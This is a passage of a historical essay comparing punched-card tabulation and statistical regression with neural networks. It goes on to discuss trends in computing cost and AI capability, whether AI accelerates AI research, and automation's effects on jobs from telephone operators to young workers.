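At the start *a* and *b* are both zero, so the gradients are −15 and −29, which are the tabulator's totals with the signs reversed. A negative gradient means raising the number would reduce the error. If the program moves each number by a tenth of its gradient, the first step gives *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 2.9. This makes the line much too steep, and the second step brings *b* back to 0.84. After about 170 steps, both numbers are within roughly 0.01 of the right values.

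The match does not depend on which cards are used. Setting both gradients to zero gives the normal equations, so the clerk with the desk calculator solved directly for the values that the program approaches gradually.

The need to solve large sets of linear equations, which tabulators could not do, also led to one of the first electronic computing machines. John Atanasoff, who taught mathematics and physics at Iowa State, had to solve such equations for his own research and knew that the statisticians did so routinely. Between 1934 and 1937 he and Brandt experimented with the laboratory's IBM equipment. They built a circuit that made a tabulator compute all the differences between the numbers in a list, but Atanasoff never completed one for solving equations. He then designed an electronic machine to solve them and built it between 1940 and 1942. Three of the nine uses he proposed for it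 were statistical. John Mauchly, later one of ENIAC's inventors, studied the machine in 1941, and the two men disagreed for the rest of their careers about what Mauchly had taken from it.

The computer's scientific origins therefore had some connection to punched cards. But Atanasoff turned to electronics because he had given up on adapting the tabulator, so the connection was more between the problems people were working on than between the machines.

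### What three cards leave out

After one run through the tabulator, the office no longer needs the cards, because the number of cards and the four sums are enough to find the line and compute every later gradient. In a neural network with several layers, the gradient for each weight is still a sum of products. For each example, the program multiplies the number that enters the weight by a measure of how much the error would change if the weighted sum changed. But both numbers generally depend on other weights, which change at every step, so no fixed list of totals can replace the examples, and the program has to keep going back to them.

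The non-linear steps between layers also allow a network to fit patterns that a weighted sum of the original columns cannot. Suppose a card has two possible holes, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each counted as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The right answer is 1 for a card with exactly one hole and 0 for a card with both or neither. With one card of each kind, the best least-squares formula gives 0.5 for all four, so it cannot distinguish them. A network gets every card right if its first layer computes *h*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *h*₂ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1, replacing any negative value with zero, and its second layer computes *h*₁ − 2*h*₂. For a card with both holes, *h*₁ is 2 and *h*₂ is 1, so the answer is 0.

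A statistician in 1930 could also have solved this by punching a third column with the product of the first two. The regression would then give the exact answer, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁*x*₂. But the statistician would have had to suspect that the combination mattered. Wallace once began a very large study to correlate the weather with the positions of the planets, which his political enemies later called "weather astrology". He could not have learned from the arithmetic that he had chosen his columns poorly.

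People choose a network's original data, but training determines the combinations that the later layers work with. It arrives at *h*₁ and *h*₂, or something equivalent, because they reduce the error. This is probably the most important difference between a network and an ordinary regression, where much of the statistician's skill went into choosing the columns.

Size is another difference. In 1931 the financier and amateur economist Alfred Cowles wanted to fit formulas with 20 or 30 variables, and his mathematical adviser told him at once that he would need punched-card machines. A language model has billions of weights. In the three-card example, the −0.5 means that each extra unit of *x* goes with half a unit less of *y*, but a single weight in a large network seldom has a meaning so easy to state.

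Even text generation has a crude punched-card version. An office could punch a card for every pair of neighbouring words in its correspondence, then sort and count the cards. If "dear" appeared 1,000 times and was followed by "sir" 600 times, the estimated probability of "sir" after "dear" would be 0.6. A language model whose only input was the previous word would arrive at the same proportions by minimising the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the actual next word.

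Counting stops working when the passages get longer. A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 25 million pairs but 125 billion sequences of three. Most of these sequences are nonsense, but even a very large collection of letters would lack many ordinary ones. The office would almost never find a match for a whole paragraph. A language model has to produce sensible probabilities for passages that are not in its training text, and it can do so because passages with different words may share features that the network has learned.

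### Fifty trials on an IBM 704

In July 1958 the US Navy showed reporters a program that learned from punched cards. It ran on the Weather Bureau's IBM 704, a large scientific computer, and simulated the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's early neural network. The operators fed in cards with squares marked on either the left or the right. At first the program did not distinguish between them, but after fifty trials it gave one response for the left and another for the right.

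The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the finished perceptron to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. It also reported that later perceptrons would recognise people and translate speech instantly. The demonstration gave little support for these predictions. The perceptron separated cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right, which anyone could have done with a tabulator and a few wires. Its novelty was that it did this without being wired for the task.

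In *The Design of an Intelligent Automaton*, written for his laboratory's magazine, Rosenblatt (1958) explained how his perceptron learned. Points on an artificial retina connect at random to many "association units". Half of these units count towards one response and half towards the other. A picture activates some units in each half, and the machine gives the response whose active units have the greater total strength. Those units then become stronger. During training, the experimenter forces the right response, so squares strengthen units in one half and circles strengthen units in the other. A new square then tends to activate more of the units strengthened by earlier squares than of those strengthened by circles.

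The strength of each unit in the perceptron is rather like a count on one of Hollerith's dials, because it goes up when a certain kind of picture appears. The tabulator's operator wrote the counts down and took them away, while the perceptron's strengths determined its response to the next picture.

Rosenblatt calculated that a perceptron with 100 units in each half, after being shown 100 squares and 100 circles, would correctly identify about 92 per cent of the shapes it had been shown and 85 per cent of new ones. He wrote that simulations on the IBM 704 had confirmed all the main predictions. He also found that, unless the experimenter intervened, the simple version could not form useful categories and ended up giving the same response to everything.

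The Office of Naval Research's *Digital Computer Newsletter* (1958) announced the perceptron as a system that could identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". The newsletter distinguished it from earlier statistical schemes for recognising patterns, saying that it did not work by executing a logical program. At the time, however, the only working perceptron was a program on an ordinary computer. Rosenblatt was more cautious that October in the Office of Naval Research's *Naval Research Reviews* (1958), writing that the machine "now exists only in concept". In the abstract of his main scientific paper, *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958), he called his own approach statistical.

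Engineers built the Mark I Perceptron with a camera of 400 pixels, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs. Rosenblatt said it could perform only the simplest recognition tasks. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published an influential book on the limits of networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. A standard illustration of these limits is the task of recognising a card with exactly one hole. More layers would remove the limits, but researchers did not yet have a widely accepted way to train them. Rosenblatt died in 1971, and by the 1980s neural networks had disappeared from AI textbooks.

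### Thirty years of rules

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang has said that "artificial intelligence" was a poor choice of words in the 1950s and that "applied statistics" would have been better. He objects to verbs such as "learn" and "know" because they suggest a mind where there is none. If he is right about the name, AI looks like a direct continuation of the work Snedecor and Wood did with tabulators.

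In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, Thomas Haigh agrees that most of today's AI systems model the statistical properties of large data sets, but he calls the suggestion that AI was always like this "quite wrong". From the 1960s to the 1980s the dominant approach was symbolic AI, the rule-based kind that Herbert Simon had helped to found. In Haigh's view, its methods owed nothing to statistics or probability. A medical program might contain the rule "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, consider meningitis". The programmer got this rule from a textbook or by interviewing a doctor, not by fitting it to patients' records, and the program contained no averages or correlations.

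Stephanie Dick (2019) writes in the essay *Artificial Intelligence* that today's AI resembles the symbolic approach "in name only". AI's founders wanted to discover the rules by which people think and reproduce them in a machine, whereas most researchers now want a system that performs well by any means. One founder, John McCarthy, had wanted a chess program that played as people do. He was still complaining about the shift away from that aim in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through far more moves than a person could.

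A defender of continuity can reply by tracing the technique instead of the name "AI". Statistical learning survived the symbolic period mostly among people who did not call their work AI. Some were engineers who studied pattern recognition, and others worked at IBM, which took up speech recognition in the 1970s in the hope of selling more large computers.

Most AI researchers then believed that a machine needed knowledge of the world to understand language. Their favourite example was "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". The sentences have the same form, but a reader must know that fruit flies exist and time flies don't to see that "flies" is a verb in the first and part of a noun in the second. IBM's group, led by Fred Jelinek, left out this knowledge and estimated how likely one word was to follow another, much as the punched-card office had counted "dear sir". Its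 best source of text was 100 million words of legal documents, which IBM had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust cases. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe took all night to process one sentence.

The revival of neural networks also came from outside the main AI laboratories. In 1986 the psychologist David Rumelhart, with Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, showed how to train networks with several layers by back-propagation, which calculates the gradient for each weight by working backwards from the error. According to Haigh, until recently people were more likely to call such systems machine learning than AI.

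Haigh's objection therefore refutes a simple history in which tabulators led to statistics and statistics led to AI. It is weaker against a history of statistical learning in which the label "AI" moved from one technique to another. But even in that history, statistical learning does not descend from the tabulator laboratories as the business computer descends from the tabulating department. After 1946 the laboratories declined as universities centralised their computing, and they returned their punched-card machines to IBM. They shared mostly mathematics with the speech researchers and the neural network specialists, and anyone could learn that from a book.

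### The case that it is all statistics

In *No Intelligence Without Statistics*, Fokoué (2025) argues, against Haigh, that the core of AI "is, and has always been, statistical". The history of symbolic AI contradicts the word "always". Fokoué also says that the electronic computer was invented to answer statistical questions on a large scale, but ENIAC's builders mainly wanted it to calculate artillery tables.

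The mathematical part of his case is much better. Statisticians often need to predict a probability, such as the chance that a borrower will repay a loan. A weighted sum can be below 0 or above 1, so logistic regression passes the sum *s* through the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which always gives a number between 0 and 1. A one-layer neural network that uses this function performs the same calculation.

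The usual training goals also come from statistics. In 1922 the British statistician R. A. Fisher set out the principle of maximum likelihood: choose the model that makes the observed data most probable. If errors follow the bell curve, this leads to least squares. If the model predicts categories, it leads to minimising −log *p*, which is also how developers train language models. Fokoué therefore describes a deep network as a stack of such regressions, and back-propagation as a way to calculate how to fit them.

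This is a fair description of a language model's final layer, which is a logistic regression with one category for every token. In a statistician's regression, however, the inputs are measurements that someone decided to collect. In a language model they come from the layers below, and nobody specified them. Those lower layers, which the word "stack" refers to, are what a regression of the 1930s lacked. Judea Pearl, who brought probability back into mainstream AI research in the 1980s, shares Fokoué's description but has criticised current methods as "just fitting a curve to data", because a good fit does not by itself show what causes what.

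### How much the arithmetic settles

The three-card example refutes one version of the break thesis, that learning from examples began with AI. Wallace and Snedecor were already deriving formulas from examples in the 1920s, partly by machine.

The fact that both machines compute sums of products supports the continuity thesis less than it seems to. Such sums also appear in ballistics, weather forecasting and computer graphics, so they cannot show a special relationship between the tabulator and AI. They were not typical of tabulator work either, since, as Robertson notes, business customers used the machines mainly to sort and manage records. The mathematics also predates the tabulator. If least squares makes AI part of an earlier history, that history began with astronomers who calculated by hand, and the only change in the 1920s was that the sums got faster.

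Comparing a network to a tabulator is also problematic because the tabulator only did the adding in a statistical laboratory. People chose the variables, planned the runs, solved the equations and decided what the answer meant. Infostory's *From Tabulating Machines to Machine Learning to Deep Learning* overlooks this when it calls the 1890 census the first large-scale machine learning project. Hollerith's machines counted people, but nobody used the counts to adjust a model, and the machines could not have done so themselves. A neural network and its training program are closer to the whole laboratory, including the clerks, because they do the adding and the fitting and also find combinations of variables that the statistician once had to think of.

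A tabulator and a neural network do not perform the same operation, but the tabulator performed one step of an operation that training also carries out. Training belongs to the same family as regression, but differs in what the model can represent and how much of the work people still have to do.

The description "applied statistics" is also little help in predicting what a system will be able to do. In 2019 Dick could reasonably write that machine learning's main task was making accurate predictions and that it showed a rather limited range of intelligent behaviour. Language models still predict the next token, but by 2026 systems built on them were proving theorems that had defeated mathematicians for generations, which nobody could have predicted from the formula for the gradient.

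People who say that a network is "only" doing arithmetic also rely on a low opinion of arithmetic that is fairly recent. Dick draws on the historian Lorraine Daston, who found that in the eighteenth century people associated difficult calculation with genius and admired mathematicians such as Gauss for calculating quickly. By the middle of the nineteenth century, after de Prony had shown that people with little education could do the same sums, calculation seemed almost the opposite of intelligence.

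## Has progress been steady or has it jumped?

A machine can perform the same operation for a century and still become important suddenly if it gets fast or cheap enough. So even if the arithmetic hasn't changed, a jump in speed could still support the break thesis. Economists and futurists have records of calculating speed that go back to clerks with pencils, but they disagree about whether these show one curve or several.

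### Clerks, calculators and computers on one scale

The most thorough comparison is *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), by the American economist William Nordhaus. It rates 253 devices by how many standard calculations they could do per second and what those calculations cost. Nordhaus set hand calculation at 1, the computing power of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80.

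The standard calculation had to change as machines did. For machines from before about 1944, Nordhaus mainly used the time taken by one addition, because commercial machines did little else. If a machine could not multiply, he assumed that its operator multiplied by repeated addition. For later computers he used formulas that also took account of memory and the length of the numbers, and for recent ones he used sets of test programs that included chess and image recognition. Errors could build up along such a chain of measures, so a colleague checked the index by timing a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on an ordinary PC. This direct test found the PC to be 470 billion times as powerful as a person, close to the index's figure of 410 billion.

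The 1890 tabulator fits Nordhaus's scale badly because it only counted. In the government's trial, it processed about one card every two seconds. Nordhaus compares the tabulator to an ant and an early IBM computer to a mouse. He admits that his measure is like comparing how mice and men move, which leaves out everything else that men can do.

### The break around 1944

The mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk. Productivity in calculation had risen by about 3 per cent a year, roughly as fast as in the economy as a whole. As late as 1946, a Japanese abacus champion in Tokyo beat the US Army's most expert operator of an electric calculator in four contests out of five.

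The rise then became much steeper. The median device in Nordhaus's data had 18 units of power from 1900 to 1939, about 1,700 in the 1940s and 118,000 in the 1950s. A statistical test gives 1944 as the most likely year for the break, although neighbouring years fit almost as well. Nordhaus had reasonably reliable figures for only 12 technologies from before 1940, and estimates for early machines could differ by a factor of three. Errors of that size might shift the date by a few years, but they could not produce a rise from 18 to 118,000.

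Progress was uneven after the break too. Nordhaus's growth rates imply these times for the cost of a calculation to halve, after allowing for inflation:

| Period | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 14 months |

There was thus a second acceleration around 1985, after a slowdown that Nordhaus could not explain.

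These figures support a break in the 1940s, but they don't show that the stored program caused it. ENIAC's speed came from vacuum tubes, and it was fast before it could store a program. The acceleration of 1985 came without any new kind of machine. Computers had used microprocessors since the 1970s and the same basic design since the 1940s. A change in the rate of improvement is therefore poor evidence of a change in what the machines do.

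The economic effects also came long after the break. Computers, software and office equipment grew from 0.1 per cent of the American capital stock in 1945 to 2.3 per cent in 2000. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption, but their comparison with electricity does not extend to cost. Relative to wages, electricity became about 6 per cent a year cheaper in the half-century after its introduction, while computing power became 47 per cent a year cheaper over six decades.

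### Kurzweil's single curve

Ray Kurzweil's chart *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm* shows how many calculations per second $1,000 could buy. It begins with machines such as Hollerith's tabulator and covers five technologies: electromechanical devices, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two, applies only to the last. Kurzweil argues that whenever one technology approached its limits, another took over and the trend continued. *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), a blog post with an updated version of the chart, describes the trend as double exponential for over a century.

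A quantity that grows exponentially doubles at regular intervals, while doubly exponential growth makes those intervals shorter over time. In the *Singularity is Near Appendix*, Kurzweil analyses computing power together with the world's knowledge of how to build computers. If computing power is proportional to this knowledge, and computers add to the knowledge in proportion to their power, both grow exponentially. The doubling time shortens only if this feedback gets stronger, for example because the industry spends more every year.

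A double exponential is nearly flat at first and steep later, and Nordhaus's data have the same general shape. The two men interpret that shape differently because Nordhaus allowed the growth rate to change abruptly and looked for the date when it did, while Kurzweil wanted one formula for the whole century. In Kurzweil's account, the Second World War is just one of several periods when one technology replaced another.

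Nordhaus's figures do not fit a single, smoothly accelerating curve. Suppose progress was 3 per cent a year in 1920, so that the cost of a calculation took 23 years to halve, and then accelerated smoothly until the cost was halving every 14 months in 2000. The halving time would have been about seven and a half years in 1950 and nearly two and a half years in 1980. It was actually 18 months around 1950 and more than three years around 1980. Progress sped up much earlier than the curve implies, then slowed when it should have been accelerating. The mismatch is easy to miss on a chart that covers fifteen powers of ten, because a machine ten times faster than the curve predicts sits only a fifteenth of the chart's height above it.

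Kurzweil expects his smooth trend to bring radical change. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), which is critical of him, quotes his forecast that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". By 2045, he expects people to have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. He calls this the Singularity, a mathematical term for a point where a function breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity. His own formula has no such point, because a double exponential is finite on every date. The break he predicts comes from what very cheap calculation would make possible.

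One can therefore deny that there was any break in the past and still consistently expect one soon. The weakest step in Kurzweil's argument is his inference from calculations to abilities, because a chart of calculations per dollar doesn't show whether anyone will have written or trained a program that uses them well.

### Bigger training runs

Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, depends on the price of computing and how much developers choose to spend. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues found that before about 2010 it doubled roughly every 20 months, in line with improvements in chips. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), citing the same researchers, says it has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, which is a fourfold increase each year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives the same rate for the largest training runs. Over ten years,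 the earlier rate multiplies training compute by about 64 and the later one by about a million.

Training compute began to grow much faster in 2010. Most of the additional growth came from higher spending on chips, rather than from chips improving three times as fast. Companies had found that larger neural networks worked better, and they bought more chips to train them.

### Two slopes on the Capabilities Index

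The capability developers gained for the money is harder to measure. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The best score rose by about 6 points a year until developers introduced reasoning models in September 2024, and has risen by about 14 points a year since then.

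Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by how well they predicted later results. One was a hyperbola, which, unlike Kurzweil's formula, reaches infinity on a definite date. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best on three of four measures. Several accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so the exact shape is uncertain. Those three measures relied heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers during training. The fourth, which gave models no outside tools and only five attempts to write working code, showed no acceleration.

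In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. Epoch AI's trend line stood at about 168, with a 90 per cent range of 164 to 174 for the next leading model. The score was about five months ahead of the trend, but roughly at the top of that range. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mention the possibility that AI is speeding up AI research, but add that Fable's score is "just one data point".

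An index like this also lacks natural units. A machine that does twice as many additions per second is twice as fast, but nobody can say whether going from 130 to 140 on the index is as large an improvement as going from 160 to 170. *General capability and capabilities generally*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the index to IQ, where the size of each step depends on the assumptions of the people who designed the scale. It also suggests that the 2024 acceleration could come from a flaw that several measures share. A straight line on this index is therefore weaker evidence of steady progress than a straight line on Nordhaus's chart would be.

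### Does AI speed up AI research?

If AI were already speeding up its own development, the effect should appear first inside the companies that build it. *Gemini 4 Argon*, a safety report Google DeepMind published in October 2026, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI had begun to automate some parts of the work, with people still involved.

Much faster coding can easily produce only a small overall gain. If a research project takes 100 days, 30 of them spent writing code, and AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project still takes 73 days. The other work, which is choosing ideas, waiting for experiments to run and working out what the results mean, still takes 70 days.

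Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to take a different view on 29 November, when he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, and that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process could run without people.

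The two statements are compatible if AI helped with many parts of the work without much shortening the whole. Things may also have changed in the weeks between them. The executive was talking about a run of new products, and a company can release models more often without improving them faster. The report assessed the research process, so its October finding is better evidence for now.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to discover a training technique as useful as one in a recent paper they had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the paper's improvement, despite experiments that cost thousands of dollars in computing. By contrast, Linford (2026) reported in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* that evaluators thought Anthropic's pace had doubled. Outsiders cannot easily check such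 a figure. METR, which tests AI systems, said in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### A steady rise and a sudden success

Even if skill improves at a constant rate, success at a particular job can come suddenly. For its mathematics measure, Epoch AI assumes that a model's chance of solving a problem depends on the gap between the model's skill and the problem's difficulty. In the simplest case, a gap of *s* gives a chance of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), the function used in logistic regression. Suppose a job has 100 steps, one wrong step ruins it, and *s* rises by 1 every year.

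| Year | *s* | Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all 100 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 88% | 0.0003% |
| 2 | 3 | 95.3% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 4 | 98.2% | 16% |
| 4 | 5 | 99.3% | 51% |
| 5 | 6 | 99.75% | 78% |
| 6 | 7 | 99.91% | 91% |

Someone who tested the model on single steps would see little change between the second year and the fourth, but for someone who needed the whole job done, it would go from useless to succeeding half the time.

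Extra attempts can have an even larger effect. If the first year's model gets up to three independent tries at each step, with a reliable checker to catch its errors, it gets 99.8 per cent of the steps right and finishes the job 84 per cent of the time, without being any more skilled than before. Real models would gain less because they tend to repeat their mistakes, but the chance to retry after a failed check is one reason a proof checker such as Lean is so useful to them.

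Something similar happened on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of advanced mathematics. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 per cent and GPT-5.5 about 75 per cent. The two models came out five months apart and differ by only 9 points on the Capabilities Index, or about seven months of progress at the recent rate. Opus 4.5 was not the best model of its time, so the frontier moved less abruptly than these scores suggest.

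The famous proofs of 2026 could have arrived in the same way, without any jump in the underlying trend. A smooth index therefore gives governments and employers little warning of which jobs AI will be able to do next year. It also does not show that AI can already do a given job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models, including the two at the top of the index, real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard the institute expects of an employee.

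### A change in kind or in budget?

Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, object to the usual history of AI as a long preamble followed by a revolution around 2012. They ask whether the recent acceleration is "a change in kind or a change in budget", and doubt that benchmark curves can answer the question. They also argue that people contribute as much as before, but in different places, most of which the usual measurements don't cover.

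The bend in training compute around 2010 looks largely like a change in budget. The acceleration of 2024 is harder to classify, because Epoch AI notes that several things changed within a few months. Developers let models use more computing to answer each question, which is mostly a matter of budget. They also changed their methods, relying more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and having models write out their reasoning.

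The effects of better methods and bigger budgets may not be separable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) discusses an estimate of how much better methods reduced the computing needed for a given result between 2012 and 2023. The estimated total reduction is 6,930-fold. Changes that depend on scale account for a factor of 2,700, which leaves a factor of about 2.6 for improvements that help at any size. A laboratory that could not afford large models would have gained little from most of the new methods.

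The distinction still matters for forecasts, because budgets have limits. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the computing capacity that the AI industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If total capacity grew 2.5-fold a year while the largest training runs kept growing fourfold, those runs' share of the total would rise about tenfold in five years. Growth that came mainly from spending would then have to slow, unless developers, or AI itself, found methods that need much less computing.

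## Has AI changed work in a new way?

Most people feel the effect of a new machine through their jobs. Offices have used data-processing machines for more than a century, and for much of that time they kept hiring more clerks. If AI has a similar effect, that would considerably strengthen the continuity thesis. If AI takes over existing tasks and then the new ones that emerge, the break may matter most in work.

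### Who did what in a machine room

A punched-card department had a strict division of labour, of the kind Pasquinelli traces back to de Prony. Some clerks punched the cards at keyboards, and others verified them by typing the same data again. In a comment on Shorpy's *May Contain Nuts*, a page about a wartime photograph, a reader recalls that the verifying machine cut a notch in every card that matched, so a card without one stood out in the deck. Operators then sorted the cards one column at a time, so ordering them by a six-digit customer number took six passes. Someone also had to wire the tabulator's plugboard for each new job.

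Most keypunch operators were women, because employers saw punching as secretarial and therefore women's work, according to the Computer History Museum's *The Punched Card's Pedigree*. Corporate data processing employed many women from the start, as Haigh notes in *Masculinity and the Machine Man*, but men and women mostly did different jobs. At the Finnish savings bank, for example, men ran the tabulators.

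For her essay *The Lost Coder* (Liukas, 2021), the children's author Linda Liukas looked for Finland's keypunch operators. She found a 1965 thesis by Leena Relander, who had designed a twelve-minute aptitude test for the job. Applicants searched for matching patterns of dots, multiplied numbers and looked for typing errors. Their average age was 24, and Relander left out the results of the few men because men punched cards only in exceptional situations. A good operator punched a few hundred cards an hour. Even 200 full cards an hour meant typing more than four characters a second.

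At the Social Insurance Institution, keypunch operators worked in two shifts, and a driver took boxes of cards across the bay to the computer many times a day. Maija-Liisa Juvonen, who trained hundreds of operators, gave a lecture in 1973 on whether keypunch work could be enriched. Programmers had more interesting work, but they depended on the operators. Marita Kaatrala, who joined the State Computer Centre in 1964, wrote her programs by hand on forms, which she sent to the keypunch department.

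Liukas says that programming itself was a woman's job in the 1950s and 1960s. The Social Insurance Institution's organisation charts support this, showing women in almost all its analyst and process designer posts. But she found no women among the entrants to the Finnish Punched Card Association's 1958 competition for clever uses of the cards. One agency's charts are probably too little evidence for a claim about the whole occupation.

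### More machines and more clerks

American office work grew as office machines spread, according to census figures. *Women's Occupations Through Seven Decades* (Women's Bureau, 1947) uses "office workers" to mean typists, stenographers, secretaries, general and shipping clerks, and operators of office machines.

| Year | Women office workers | Share of all office workers | Share of all working women |
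|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 930 | 3.1% | under 0.05% |
| 1890 | 45,553 | 20.8% | 1.1% |
| 1910 | 386,765 | 37.4% | 5.2% |
| 1920 | 1,038,390 | 49.6% | 12.0% |
| 1930 | 1,482,947 | 53.1% | 13.8% |
| 1940 | 1,863,154 | 54.1% | 14.3% |

The number of male office workers also rose by about 1.55 million over the seventy years, so women did not get these jobs by replacing men.

The tabulator does not explain this growth. The largest increase came between 1910 and 1920, before punched cards were common in American companies, and the Women's Bureau attributes the rise mainly to the typewriter and to large corporations' need for records. The census first counted office machine operators separately in 1930, when 32,064 women did this work, and by 1940 there were about 55,000. The category included people who ran duplicators and addressing machines as well as those who punched, sorted and tabulated cards,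 yet it covered only 3 per cent of women office workers.

Bookkeeping may show the machines' effect more directly. The number of women bookkeepers, accountants and cashiers had grown in every decade since 1870, but it fell by 2.4 per cent in the 1930s, when punched-card accounting became mainstream, though the Depression could also explain the fall. The Bureau pointed out that machines let firms do accounting that would have cost too much by hand, which is one reason offices could buy more machines and still need more clerks. It was less sure that the jobs had stayed as good. Offices were splitting the work into repetitive tasks, and the Bureau questioned how far the work was still "mental".

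National totals can also hide a large loss of jobs. The number of women working as telephone operators rose from 178,379 in 1920 to 235,259 in 1930, just as telephone companies were starting to replace them with machines. Seeing the effect requires comparing places that had the machines with places that did not.

### The telephone exchanges

In 1920 about 4 per cent of young, white, American-born working women were telephone operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Turnover was so high that around 14 per cent of white women born in America about 1900 probably did the job at some point. Then AT&T, which ran most of the network, began to introduce telephones with dials. Each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses that moved switches at the exchange until they completed the circuit. Engineers prepared each exchange for two or three years, then changed it over in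 a few minutes.

Cities replaced telephone operators with dial service at different times, which makes this the best-measured case of automation from the period. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed over in 1924, but Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, kept its operators until 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, collected the dates from company records and local newspapers. They used every census from 1910 to 1940 to compare 261 cities that changed over by 1940 with nearly 2,600 that did not. If young women's employment fell by two points in both groups, for example, the dial did not cause the fall. The comparison also accounts for population, because larger cities tended to change over first.

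After the change, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 per cent and did not recover, but the share of young women in work stayed about the same. Operator jobs equal to 0.66 per cent of all white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 disappeared, while the group's employment rate rose by an estimated 0.03 percentage points. The margin of error is about 0.8 points either way, which is larger than the loss itself. The study is therefore good evidence against a collapse in young women's employment, but it is too imprecise to show that every lost job was replaced.

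Young women found other work, some of it worse. Among those with jobs, the share working as telephone operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurants rose by 0.8 points and the share working as typists or secretaries by 0.5. Teenagers went mainly into restaurants, which paid less. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not previously employed secretaries in that city. "Medical stenographer", for example, became a job title in this period.

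Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. They found no general fall in wages, though their data could not rule out a rise or fall of 10 per cent. Employment fell after the changeover in cities where the Depression was most severe, and cities dominated by manufacturing seem to have created fewer new jobs for young women.

Women who were already operators lost much more than young women who had never been operators, who could train as typists instead. Feigenbaum and Gross traced some 27,000 operators from one census to the next, ten years later, using family trees on a genealogy website to find their married names. They compared these operators with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods. After ten years, operators from cities that had changed over were about 4 percentage points less likely to be working,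 and those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely. Operators who were still working were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

### Young workers since ChatGPT

Cities did not each switch to AI on a particular date, so Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, compare occupations. They use records from the payroll company ADP, which cover 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month at a fixed set of firms. They divide occupations into five groups by how easily language models could automate their tasks, and follow employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026.

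Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent, and even the most exposed group of occupations grew by about 4 per cent. But the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups, while it rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 rather than 110 for every 100 young workers at the start). The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

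Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people used AI mainly to do a task for them, while employment was flat or rising where they used it mainly to help them work. One possible explanation is that AI can replace knowledge from textbooks, which is most of what a graduate has to offer, more easily than knowledge from experience.

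Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. The ADP sample has too many large firms. About 30 per cent of its records lacked a job title, although the results changed little when the researchers filled in missing occupations from workers' other records.

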